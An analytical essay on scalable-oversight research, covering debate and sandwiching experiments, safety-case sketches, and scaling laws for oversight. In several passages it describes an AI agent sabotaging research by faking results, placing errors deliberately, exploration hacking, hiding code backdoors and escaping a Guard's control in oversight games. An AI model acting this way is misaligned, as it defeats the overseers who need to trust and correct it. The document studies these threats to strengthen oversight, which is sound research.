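Some researchers doubt that stronger debaters or better judges would make oversight experiments much more informative. They worry that a method could succeed on every system people can check and then fail on the first one they can't check. People would need to know why the method works before trusting it on such a system, and they can't learn that from a good score alone.

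### Objections to Cotra's proposal in 2021

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, then both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for theoretical work on alignment, commented on a draft of Cotra's proposal. Yudkowsky mainly objected that it treated the model as a black box. Nobody knew where GPT-3's network stored medical information or how to make the model use it. Rewarding better answers would leave people just as ignorant of what was happening inside the model, and he expected that ignorance to be fatal once models were far more capable than people. He had more hope for almost any approach that involved studying the model's internals.

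In response, Cotra changed the draft to put less weight on human feedback. She was interested in studying models' internals but did not know what a good project would look like. She also doubted that tools resembling neuroscience would still help when a model used concepts its overseers did not understand.

Yudkowsky also warned against reading too much into a success. If non-experts use a new method to get answers that experts then confirm, the method may have worked because the model was too weak to predict human psychology in detail, the training put little pressure on the method, or the test questions resembled the training questions. Any of these conditions might not hold for a much more capable system, so he wanted researchers to list them alongside their results. Funders could easily ask for such a list.

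He did see some value in experiments that tested whether a system could avoid fooling gullible people while less gullible people could still check, and he endorsed Cotra's description of his view as "cautious relative optimism". He said that if Open Philanthropy turned down a project as good as the one on Reddit summaries, he would write to other funders or possibly have MIRI pay for it.

Hubinger worried that a team trying to make GPT-3 give good medical advice would spend most of its time on engineering specific to medicine. He wanted models to tell people everything the models know, and thought researchers would make faster progress by working on that directly. Cotra replied that usefulness was only a check that the team had picked a hard enough problem, and that researchers should skip the work of turning a model into a product. She also thought a campaign for "honest" models would attract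 people to work on errors that anyone could spot, when the interesting cases were those where the model knew more than its overseers. Hubinger said he had not considered this and was more convinced, though he still expected a lot of useless product engineering.

Cotra also told him that she saw these experiments as a strong baseline. She said anyone who believed they had a special insight should pursue it for at least a couple of years, and return to the baseline if it was not going well. Theoretical programmes rarely have a deadline, and a funder could reasonably ask for one.

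John Wentworth objected to the proposal, arguing that a project judged only by human approval cannot detect answers that look good without being good, because those answers win approval too. He considered such projects useless at best. At worst, he thought they would do harm, because results that only looked good would also impress investors and other researchers. To illustrate the underlying difficulty, he described someone who asks an AI to design a fusion power generator and does not think to ask whether the design could easily become a bomb.

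Wentworth exempted sandwiching from this criticism because experts check the answers, and he thought it was the most promising part of the proposal. But he saw an 80% chance that, without a major conceptual advance, nobody would find a method that worked across subjects. Cotra replied that few people had tried, so nobody knew how hard the problem was. Wentworth thought people had been trying for centuries. A business owner who knows no law, working with a well-meaning lawyer who doesn't know exactly what the owner wants, will usually write a worse contract than an owner who knows the law.

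The evidence since then does not settle his prediction. Debate has helped judges when only the debaters could read a text, and has helped much less when the judge could read it too. He expected this kind of dependence on the task. But researchers have tried only a few protocols, mostly without training models to use them. Wentworth also thought that failed attempts might lead to conceptual progress, so his pessimism about the method was compatible with funding the experiments.

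### Experiments that fill gaps in an argument

The objections of 2021 gave experimenters little guidance on what to do instead, but the alignment research agenda that UK AISI published in 2025 gives them much more. UK AISI's researchers begin by sketching a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They turn the steps that nobody can yet support into research problems, which they try to hand to people with the right expertise, including mathematicians and cognitive scientists who have never worked on alignment. UK AISI argues that researchers otherwise drift towards problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect others that matter as much to the safety case.

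The theoretical part of the argument is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a system will meet some specification if it is trained with enough resources, such as training time, good human data and network capacity. The proof describes where training ends up, so a developer needs separate evidence that a real training run has got there. Pfau's *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* presents this as a middle ground between testing a model on collections of examples, which cannot cover every case in advance, and proving that a particular model will always behave safely, which seems too hard.

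Such guarantees usually allow a small error rate, ε. Standard learning theory treats the errors as random. UK AISI points out that a sufficiently advanced model might choose which cases to get wrong, so a developer also has to show that a few deliberately placed errors could not cause a disaster.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked through an example. An AI agent does research for an AI company inside a data centre with no outside connection. It works for perhaps 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the data centre. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. The developer has to defend four claims:

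1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives correct answers, apart from a small share of errors.
3. The error rate stays low during use, because training continues.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The fourth claim rests on a calculation, shown here with illustrative numbers. An agent that takes 2,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1% will make about two errors per run. If it needs 20 to get a false paper past the checks, sabotage in a single run is very unlikely, even if it places its errors as cleverly as possible. The calculation fails if the agent can coordinate across runs, which is why the company resets the data centre.

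The second claim shows where theory needs an experiment. Buhl and colleagues imagine an ideal debate, far too large to run, in which the debaters explore every argument and counterargument and a judge rules on each. They hope to prove that a real debate, which follows only one line of argument, reaches nearly the same answer. That proof would be useful only if the ideal debate gives true answers, which depends on the judges. Their random mistakes should average out over training, but if they make systematic mistakes, such as reliably falling for a certain kind of bad argument, training will teach the agent to exploit them.

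The developer therefore has to show that human judges' systematic error stays below some limit. A proof about the game cannot establish that, so Buhl and colleagues propose trial debates with people. Experimenters could compare the verdicts with known answers in mathematics, but in subjects without known answers they could only check that the verdicts look reasonable and show no familiar bias. Buhl and colleagues list what could undermine this evidence: results from mathematics may not carry over, judges may have biases nobody has identified, and nobody knows how low the error has to be. The developer must also show that a model trained to imitate human judges does so accurately, because that model would decide most of the debates.

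An experiment designed for this step would differ from most of those run so far. The accuracy that Michael and colleagues reported for human debates, for example, does not separate judges' systematic errors from random ones or from the honest debaters' lapses. A ten-point advantage for debate over consultancy would not show whether judges' errors follow a pattern that a debater could exploit. To support the safety case, experimenters would have to test for such a pattern by giving judges the narrow questions that finally decide a debate.

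UK AISI still considers sandwiching useful, but warns that tasks people can easily check may also be unusually easy for alignment methods, and so may hide the ways those methods fail. It suggests two other kinds of experiment. In the first, researchers test an assumption in the theoretical argument, which may not require a task beyond human ability. In the second, one team trains a model to have a bad goal, and another team applies an alignment method without knowing what the first team did. Researchers then measure how much of the bad behaviour remains.

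Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques. One of its largest gaps is that they do not know how to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy during training so that training will not reinforce it. They also leave the evidence blank in two other places. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the broader criticism that alignment researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify a finished system at deployment, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. If that is right, the good record of safety cases in those industries only weakly supports the alignment version.

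The sketch is useful as a research plan even if nobody completes the argument, because it shows which experiments would matter most if they went badly. But it can include only the problems its writers have thought of. Experiments with human debaters revealed one of the main known obstacles to debate, the obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that neither debater can efficiently locate. Theorists had not predicted this problem, though they could easily describe it afterwards.

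### Resolution's founding argument

Several people behind UK AISI's agenda have since left to pursue a larger version of it. In June 2026 they joined researchers from Timaeus, a group that applies mathematical theories of learning to alignment, to found a nonprofit called Sequent, now named Resolution. Its founders believe that superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and they doubt that AI companies' experiments will give anyone confidence in its safety before it is trained. They think the companies' methods work but give little insight into when those methods will stop working.

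Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution's research and co-invented debate, told 80,000 Hours that he expects a sharp change as models pass human ability, because people will no longer be able to supervise them reliably. He said that all of today's data comes from before that change, and gave three ways to learn about what happens after it. Researchers can study the most capable models available, as the companies do. They can design a small experiment around an obstacle they expect to meet later. Or they can write down a mathematical model of a superintelligent system and ask whether an oversight protocol would work on it. He said that no current method passes the mathematical test, even in a simplified setting.

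Irving distrusts the assumption that good behaviour will carry over to new situations, partly because of his experience at DeepMind. Around 2022 his team had a model that avoided racist statements when it answered factual questions. After they trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. This is one anecdote about a weak model, and Irving accepts that better models may generalise better. He also said current models can manage only a few turns of adversarial argument before their accuracy declines. That is hard to reconcile with Llama 3.1 competing well against experienced debaters over six turns, though a debater can persuade an audience without staying accurate.

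Resolution also wants theory because it plans to automate much of its research. AI agents can produce many promising results, some of which will be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. If each idea needs support from both a proof and an experiment, fewer false ones should get through. The founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but concede that their proofs will concern simplified models, so another experiment could always add confidence. The concession is more accurate, because we can learn little about a real learner from a proof about a simplified one until someone has tested whether the simplifications hold.

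Resolution acknowledges that all of its bets could fail. It knows of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed, so it plans to pursue many at once. With ten independent bets, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 65%. Resolution gives no such figures, and its bets are probably not independent, because most would suffer if theory turned out to reveal little about real neural networks or if superintelligence arrived too soon.

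Irving would also count it as a success to show that a protocol cannot work, since companies could then avoid it. But a theory team that fails to find a proof after three years has not shown that none exists. Its funder can't tell whether the idea was wrong or the team wasn't good enough, which is also the problem with a null result in an experiment. Irving thinks companies neglect theory because experiments have served machine learning so well for decades. He accepts that they may be right, and wants the field to pursue both theory and experiments.

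### Measuring how oversight changes with the capability gap

Experimenters can answer part of this argument by measuring a trend. A test of one weak model supervising one strong model gives little evidence about larger capability gaps, but testing many pairs may show how success changes as the gap grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, with up to 14 models in four games. In each game, an overseer called the "Guard" tries to stop an opponent called the "Houdini" from escaping its control.

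They played the models against each other in both roles and used the win rates to give each model two Elo ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. If these ratings are G and H, the Guard's chance of winning is:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

They then plotted the ratings against each model's general Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off when greater general ability no longer helped.

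The slopes differed between games. In debate, where the judge is the Guard, more capable models were better judges on three of the four sets of questions, but they were no better at misleading a judge. When the task was to hide a backdoor in a computer program, capability helped the attacker more than the overseer. This was because stronger models wrote working backdoors more often; their backdoors were no harder to spot. Any theory of oversight would need facts like these, and experiments seem to be the only way to get them.

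Finally, Engels and colleagues estimated how well oversight would work in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so they multiplied the stages' chances of success and chose the number of stages that gave the highest overall chance. The table gives their estimates for a gap of 400 general Elo points between the first overseer and the final system, which means voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

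| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The debate figure is not comparable with the others, because a judge who guesses gets a single debate right half the time.

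These percentages were calculated from the fitted lines, since nobody ran the staged oversight itself. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, only 274 points, so a gap of 400 must include a system outside the tested range. Engels and colleagues assumed that the lines continue straight beyond that range. They also told the models to behave deceptively, and a model that has learned to deceive through training may behave differently.

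These results assume straight lines, which Irving disputes, so they cannot show that he is wrong about superintelligence. They also give little reason to hope that oversight in stages will be enough, since the estimates are low and fall further as the gap grows. Another proposal is to reduce the need for extrapolation by testing an oversight procedure directly on the model a company intends to deploy.

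Researchers can test the curves now, which they can't do with an argument about a sudden change at human level. Much stronger models have appeared since early 2025, when Engels and colleagues ran most of their games. A team could use the existing curves to predict how the new models will do as Guards and Houdinis, publish the predictions, and then play the games. If the predictions held, extending the curves a little further would be more reasonable. If they failed, there would be much less reason to trust the curves past the point where people can check the results, and a stronger case for spending the next grant on theory.

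## Null results: did the idea fail or the test?

A null result means that an experiment found no reliable advantage for the method it tested. The cause may be an idea failure, where the method does not work even when people carry it out well, or an implementation failure, where the models, participants, training or test were inadequate. The headline score can look the same in both cases, but an idea failure is a reason to stop funding the method, while an implementation failure is a reason to repair the experiment.

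### How far a null should lower a funder's estimate

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on the quality of the test. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 40% chance that an oversight method works. An adequate test detects a working method 80% of the time, so it misses one 20% of the time. The false-positive rate is 5%, so a method that does not work produces a null 95% of the time. If the funder knows that the test was adequate, then after a null:

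P(works) = (0.40 × 0.20) / (0.40 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.95) = 0.08 / 0.65 ≈ 0.12

Now suppose there is only an even chance that the test was adequate. An inadequate test cannot tell a working method from a useless one, so it produces a null 95% of the time either way. The chance that a working method produces a null is then 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.575, and:

P(works) = (0.40 × 0.575) / (0.40 × 0.575 + 0.60 × 0.95) = 0.23 / 0.80 ≈ 0.29

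The same disappointing score therefore lowers the estimate to 0.12 in one case and to just under 0.30 in the other. If the funder later learns that the test was inadequate, the estimate returns to 0.40, because that test would probably have produced a null whether or not the idea works. A funder whose cutoff for continuing is 0.20 should find out which case applies before paying for another experiment.

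The null result is also weak evidence that the test was inadequate, raising the chance of that from 50% to 59% in this example. An advocate who suspects the experiment after a bad result is therefore reasoning correctly, up to a point. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but researchers can often find out whether a test was adequate, and the history of debate experiments shows how.

### Debate about short stories, 2022 to 2024

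The longest series of comparable experiments uses QuALITY, the story questions from Anthropic's 2023 project. These experiments test whether arguments for a right and a wrong answer help a judge who has not properly read the story.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers. Each argued for one answer in up to 500 characters, chose one to three short passages as evidence, and earned a bonus whenever a judge picked that answer. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds per question and could open the whole story. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, the story with the writers' passages, or the story with both passages and arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and passages but no arguments.

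The researchers wrote that this was not strong evidence against debate in general. The writers had argued independently, so neither side pointed out flaws in the other's case, and the researchers suggested that debate might need more than one turn. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) tested this by adding a round of counter-arguments. The experiment also used only the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and allowed them five minutes per judgement. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and passages, and 72.2% of the time when they also read both rounds of argument. When judges were rewarded more strongly for abstaining if unsure, the figures were 66.7% and 64.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Raters scored the arguments above seven out of ten on average, so bad writing is an unlikely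 explanation for the null result.

Michael and colleagues changed much more. Twelve of their 19 participants came from a university debating team. Judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. They had unlimited time, could question the debaters, and could continue for as many rounds as they liked for a small penalty to their score. Judges were 84% accurate under debate (154 sessions) and 74% accurate under consultancy (96 sessions). A gap at least that large would appear about 4% of the time if debate made no difference (p = 0.04).

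"Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts" gives three possible reasons why debate helped its judges when it had not helped those of Parrish and colleagues: the debates had no fixed length, judges could ask questions, and judges could not read the story. Because all three changed together, the experiment cannot show which one mattered. The conditions also ran at different times, since data collection started in February 2023 but the team introduced consultancy only in June, and the participants changed over those months.

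*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with models and tested several of these explanations separately. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model without access to the story picked the most persuasive. Software marked quotations that matched the text. The researchers trained 30 human judges, kept 21, and collected 953 judgements in the final phase. They also used models as judges.

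| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran debates between models on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. When only the debaters had the text, debate again beat both assigned consultancy and the judge answering alone, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, which did no better with debate than alone. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, the results depended on the judge. On the text-only tasks, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, did not reliably help Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemma less accurate. It also made Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate when that model judged debates between copies of itself.

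Kenton and colleagues thought GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 were the most informative judges, because Gemma was probably too weak to use the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. This interpretation is sensible, but they made it after seeing the scores. It would have been stronger if they had decided in advance which judges to count.

### Results since 2024

More recently, a null result was again followed by a success. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions on coding problems and visual puzzles, tied in four and did better in one. Judges saw the full problem, and debaters chose their own positions. In one of the coding set-ups, judges approved 90% of incorrect solutions after a debate, compared with 39% after consultancy and 30% when they saw no speeches. Debate did the most harm when both debaters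 were wrong. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right.

Three months later the same two researchers, now with Naman Goyal, found that debate helped in three of five model pairings. Elasky and colleagues reported gains of 7 to 16 points in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones. But they had also switched to stronger models and harder problems, so it is unclear which change reversed the result.

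In the May experiments, the researchers changed one thing at a time. With one pair of models, debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points. When they replaced only the judge with a larger model, the advantage fell to 3.3 points, because the larger judge already did well without a critic. When they kept the original judge and simplified its instructions, the advantage fell to 7.3 points, again mainly because consultancy improved. Debate kept an advantage on coding problems even when they added a second consultant, so extra computing alone does not explain its benefit. A null result with a strong judge may therefore show only that the judge needed little help.

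When a weak judge gains nothing from a debate, the adversarial format may be at fault, and the same advisers might still be useful in another arrangement. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which the advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. This format beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge but trailed it by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger judges.

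Debate has helped human judges even when the experimenters did not hide a text from them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared 448 debate sessions with 448 consultancies on claims about COVID-19 and found that people judged more accurately after debates. The October 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues are another example. These experiments also tested whether a debate on one question improved answers to a related question. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which Carro and colleagues describe as transfer, but their statistical test gave p = 1.0. This null result is weak evidence either way because their human experiments averaged only about a hundred people each.

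### What separated the nulls from the successes

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the teams' different comparison groups. In both experiments by Parrish and colleagues, the main comparison group also saw the passages that the two opposing writers had chosen. The null result therefore means that arguments added nothing to a good selection of quotations. Similarly, in Khan and colleagues' successful experiment, model judges did much better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, and worst with arguments alone. If Parrish and colleagues had compared the full single-turn debate with the story alone, their result would have pointed in debate's favour.

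The result also depends on which form of consultancy debate is compared with. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, judges were nine percentage points more accurate with debate than with one consultant, on both easy and hard questions. When judges instead read two consultants, one arguing for each answer, debate's advantage shrank to 0.3 points on easy questions and 3.7 on hard ones. Most of debate's benefit over a single consultant apparently came from showing judges a case for both answers.

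Average accuracy can also hide an improvement. Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with a version of debate in which one model picks its answer and an opponent argues for the other. Judges were no more accurate overall when there was an opponent, and they were less accurate on the hidden-text tasks, but they were much better at catching the first model's wrong answers.

Later experiments tested some of the differences between the nulls and the successes on their own, so the remaining uncertainty is fairly specific.

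| What changed | What later tests found | Isolated or confounded? |
|---|---|---|
| Debater skill | More persuasive model debaters made judges more accurate in Khan and colleagues' experiment | Isolated for models, confounded for people |
| Number of turns | Extra turns gave no reliable benefit to people or models | Isolated |
| Judge's questions | People did equally well with and without them | Isolated |
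| Judge training | A few worked examples raised one model judge's accuracy by about six points | Isolated for models, confounded for people |
| Quoted evidence | Accuracy fell when debaters could not use verified quotations | Isolated |
| Judge's access to the text | Debate's advantage over an unaided judge was clearest when the text was hidden, but the tasks differed too | Confounded |
| Comparison condition | Debate's advantage nearly disappeared against two consultants on easy questions | Isolated |

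Michael and colleagues gave three explanations for their success: longer debates, judges' questions, and hiding the story from judges. The first two did not help when other researchers varied them separately, although those researchers did not use practised human debaters. The hidden story remains a good candidate, and testing it directly would be cheap because Parrish and colleagues released 2,944 arguments from their single-turn experiment. A team could show these arguments to new judges and let only half of them open the story. If the arguments helped only the judges without the story, the 2022 null results would mostly reflect the set-up.

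### How to check whether a null counts

The first thing to check is statistical power, the chance that an experiment would detect a benefit of a given size, because checking it takes very little work. The funder should first decide what size of benefit would justify the next grant. Michael and colleagues found no advantage for debate with GPT-4 when they compared 87 debates with 76 consultancies. If the sessions were independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 percentage points worse than consultancy to about 10 points better. The benefit with human debaters was about 10 points, so the experiment could not rule out an equal benefit with GPT-4.

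Elasky and colleagues reported their null results more usefully. For the two pairings where debate did not help, they calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting gains of 3.3 and 4.6 points, and concluded only that debate gave no benefit larger than about three to five points. Doing this calculation before collecting data is better still. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) did so in *Confirmation bias* for a study that found no overall advantage for the protocol it tested.

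A faulty answer key also makes a real benefit harder to detect. Elasky and Nakasako found broken tests in 171 of the 1,140 coding tasks they had planned to use, and ambiguous instructions in 208. After they cleaned up the tasks, judges' measured accuracy rose by 20 to 25 points.

A positive control is a condition known to produce an effect, which shows that the experiment could have detected one. The quotations were the positive control in the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues. They raised accuracy, so the judges must have been paying some attention and the questions cannot have been impossible. In the second experiment, the researchers dropped the story-only condition because they had already shown that quotations helped. That saved money but left them with no positive control for the new judges and the longer time limit.

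The obvious control for a new debate experiment is a debate about a story the judge can't see, where several teams have found a benefit. The researchers can run the same models and instructions on a few hundred questions about such stories. If debate doesn't help there either, something is probably wrong with the implementation. Success on a control with a very large effect is less reassuring, because an experiment can detect a large effect and still miss a small one.

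The next check is whether the participants did what the protocol requires. In the single-turn experiment, judges typically spent 57 seconds on a question when they had arguments to read and 54 seconds when they did not, although the two arguments could add up to 1,000 characters. Many must have skimmed the arguments or spent less time on the story. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a more serious problem. The researchers wanted people who could not program to judge debates about what code would output. They dropped the project in that form after two pilots, chiefly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus would not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. This outcome is almost no evidence about whether debate works, but the pilots let the researchers avoid a full experiment that would have been hard to interpret.

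A judge's failure to follow the protocol can itself be evidence about whether the idea works. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts to see whether judges checked claims for themselves before reaching a correct verdict. In one of the pairings where debate did not help, the judge checked claims in 67–82% of the reviewed cases under consultancy but only 16–31% once a critic took part. The standard instructions for the coding tasks already told judges to work through an example, so clearer wording may not be enough. The null result was an implementation failure if training makes such a judge check again and debate then helps, but it reflects a weakness of debate itself if judges keep deferring to the critic whatever researchers do.

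A null result may also reflect too little effort at elicitation, which means getting a model to show the ability it has. Khan and colleagues tracked elicitation by a debater's win rate, which shows whether its arguments are becoming more persuasive and doesn't require an answer key. Their strongest debater improved as they chose from more drafts, up to about 16, and then levelled off. A team that reaches such a plateau can fairly say it tried hard enough with that technique. Elasky and Nakasako chose the best of only four speeches, which improved debate on the puzzles by up to 7.5 points while consultancy hardly changed or got worse. Their null result on those puzzles was therefore partly due to too little effort. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear benefit from choosing among four.

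Researchers should put the same effort into the comparison condition. A team that spends weeks refining its debate instructions but only an afternoon on consultancy is likely to find a benefit that others can't reproduce. The drop from 14.0 to 7.3 points after Elasky and colleagues simplified the judge's instructions shows how large this effect can be.

Finally, anyone who blames a null result on the implementation should predict what a better one would show. For example, Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need several turns, but their next experiment counted against this. After comparing GPT-4 with human debaters, Michael and colleagues predicted that more skilful advisers would make judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. Khan and colleagues found this pattern a few months later with model debaters of varying persuasiveness. The prediction was a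 good one because it required accuracy to move in opposite directions in the two conditions, whereas easier questions or a better judge would probably have raised both scores.

A null result that passes these checks should lower an estimate of 0.40 to something like 0.12. One that clearly fails a check should hardly change the estimate, and most nulls will fall in between. The size of the change also depends on the claim. The 2022 experiments are fairly good evidence that written arguments add little to well-chosen quotations when the judge can open the text, especially as Khan and colleagues found the same with model judges that could not open it. But the 2022 experiments are poor evidence about whether debate helps someone who has no other way to check.

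### When repeated nulls should count

A determined advocate will usually find an excuse for a null result in one of these five checks. Debate's supporters have at different times blamed too few turns, unskilled debaters, judges' access to the text, models that had not been trained for debate, and critics who were no better than the judge. Several of these explanations were right or partly right, but a funder cannot pay to test every new one.

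One safeguard is to track what the advocate still claims. Advocates originally hoped that debate would help a weaker judge. At least for model judges, the evidence now supports the narrower claim that debate helps when the debaters can quote a text the judge cannot see, or when the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checks what the critic says. Narrowing a claim in response to evidence is good science, but each added condition may not hold in real use, so a funder should ask whether the narrower claim would still be worth the money.

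Repeated nulls are stronger evidence against a method when the experiments' possible flaws are unrelated. Suppose three experiments each have an even chance of being adequate, and all produce nulls. If their possible flaws are unrelated, each null multiplies the odds that the method works by 0.575 / 0.95, or about 0.61. Together they lower the probability from 0.40 to 0.13, about as much as one null from a test that the funder knows was adequate. If all three share the same possible flaw, such as a debater that may be too weak, they lower it only to 0.25.

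A funder who had applied this to the two 2022 experiments would have lowered their estimate from 0.40 to about 0.26. This assumes the experiments might share a flaw, since judges could open the story in both. An estimate of 0.26 is high enough to justify an experiment with a different design, which Michael and colleagues then ran. A third version of the old design would have been almost worthless, because another null result would have lowered the estimate only to 0.25. Repeating an experiment with more participants helps when the problem was low power. Otherwise the money is better spent on a test that could not fail for the same reason.

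Repeated null results should count against the idea that adding turns improves debate. Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from a second round with human writers and judges. Khan and colleagues found that model judges did best after one or two rounds, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three on a wider range of tasks. Judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates between models that had trained for each length, and Elasky and colleagues found that removing rebuttals made no measurable difference. These experiments used different judges, debaters and tasks, so it is hard to think of one flaw that would explain all the results. The main evidence that more turns might help is that some of the judges who made mistakes in Michael and colleagues' human debates had stopped early, but the study did not test whether another round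 would have corrected those mistakes.

A funder could therefore reasonably stop funding longer debates as a way to improve verdicts, unless someone can explain why all these teams missed the benefit. For each other explanation of a null result, the funder could agree to pay for one good test, on the same terms as when an advocate blames weak models. Once the most plausible explanations have each failed such a test, the funder should treat that version of the method as a failed idea, even though someone could still suggest another experiment.

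## Positive results: did the oversight method do the work?

A positive result is strong evidence for a method only if a useless method would seldom have produced it. But a useless method can do well in oversight experiments. People know some things the model doesn't, and the model is right about much of the rest, so a person working with the model may outscore either one alone, even if the person can't tell when the model is wrong. This may have happened in one of the field's most influential early successes.

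### The 2022 chatbot trial

Bowman and colleagues tested whether people could get reliable answers from an unreliable chatbot, an Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters. They used two sets of four-option questions. One was MMLU, which contains practice exam questions at school, university and professional level, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other was QuALITY, the story questions that debate researchers also used. The stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the chatbot to find the relevant passages.

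The researchers hired five participants for each task. One person in each group beat the model without its help, scoring 84% on the exam questions in one case and 89% on the stories in the other. They left out both people's results, because overseers in a sandwiching experiment have to lack something the model can supply. They acknowledged that excluding them made it harder to notice cases where the model's help is no use. The human results below come from the remaining four people per task.

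| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, people using the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best score on its own. In their notes, participants credited much of this gain to how they questioned the model. On the exam questions, they asked for definitions and single facts before the full question, or asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question. They also reset the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. On the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up.

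Bowman and colleagues concluded that current models could help people with difficult tasks. They did not think the method was good enough for high-stakes use, partly because participants sometimes believed confident false claims. When the combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

### How a pair can win without catching errors

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on the exam questions, participants sent fewer messages before correct answers than before wrong ones (4.52 on average against 5.60, p = 0.013). They did best when they sent none. The gap was wider when the original team repeated the trial with a stronger model (3.61 against 5.80). If cross-examination had produced the good scores, one might expect more of it before correct answers.

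Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may often have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. As an invented example, suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions, knows which 40 they are, and would have to guess on the rest. The model is right 60% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person keeps their own 40 answers and copies the model's answers to the other 60 questions, they get 76 right on average, compared with 55 for the person alone and 60 for the model alone.

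| Questions | Person alone | Model alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 the person knows | 40 | 24 | 40 |
| 60 the person doesn't know | 15 | 36 | 36 |
| All 100 | 55 | 60 | 76 |

The person and model together score 16 points higher than the model alone and 21 points higher than the person alone. All three totals are close to the real scores on the exam questions. But on the 60 questions where the person needed help, the person accepted all 24 of the model's errors.

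In this example, the pair's advantage over the model is k × (1 − m), where k is the share of answers the person knows and m is the model's accuracy. With k = 0.4 and m = 0.6, the advantage is 16 percentage points, but it falls to 8 points when the model reaches 80% accuracy and to 2 points at 95%. It disappears sooner if the model learns everything the person knows, because the model then makes errors only on questions where the person defers to it. A laboratory that expanded a programme because of the 16-point advantage would see the benefit shrink with each new model.

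The message counts fit this explanation but don't prove it. People probably send more messages about hard questions and also get more of those questions wrong, however carefully they check. Recchia and colleagues say only that deference may explain some of the gain. A more direct test would count how often the pair correctly answered questions that participants could not answer alone and the model got wrong.

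The reading task showed no such pattern. Participants sent 4.53 messages before correct answers and 4.54 before wrong ones. They had never read the stories, so they couldn't answer from memory, and deferring to the model would only have matched its score. They beat that score, and their notes suggest they did so by checking the model's claims against the text. This makes the reading result the better evidence for oversight, though it comes from only four people and depends on having a trustworthy text to check against. Part of the gain may also have come from better prompting, since a model told to find a quotation before answering might have scored higher by itself.

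### Two experiments with harder questions

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions that few participants could answer from memory. The topics were contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two options, and the researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right 75% of the time.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. The researchers taught them the questioning techniques that Bowman's participants had recommended. Before chatting, half also saw a one-turn debate in which the model argued for each answer.

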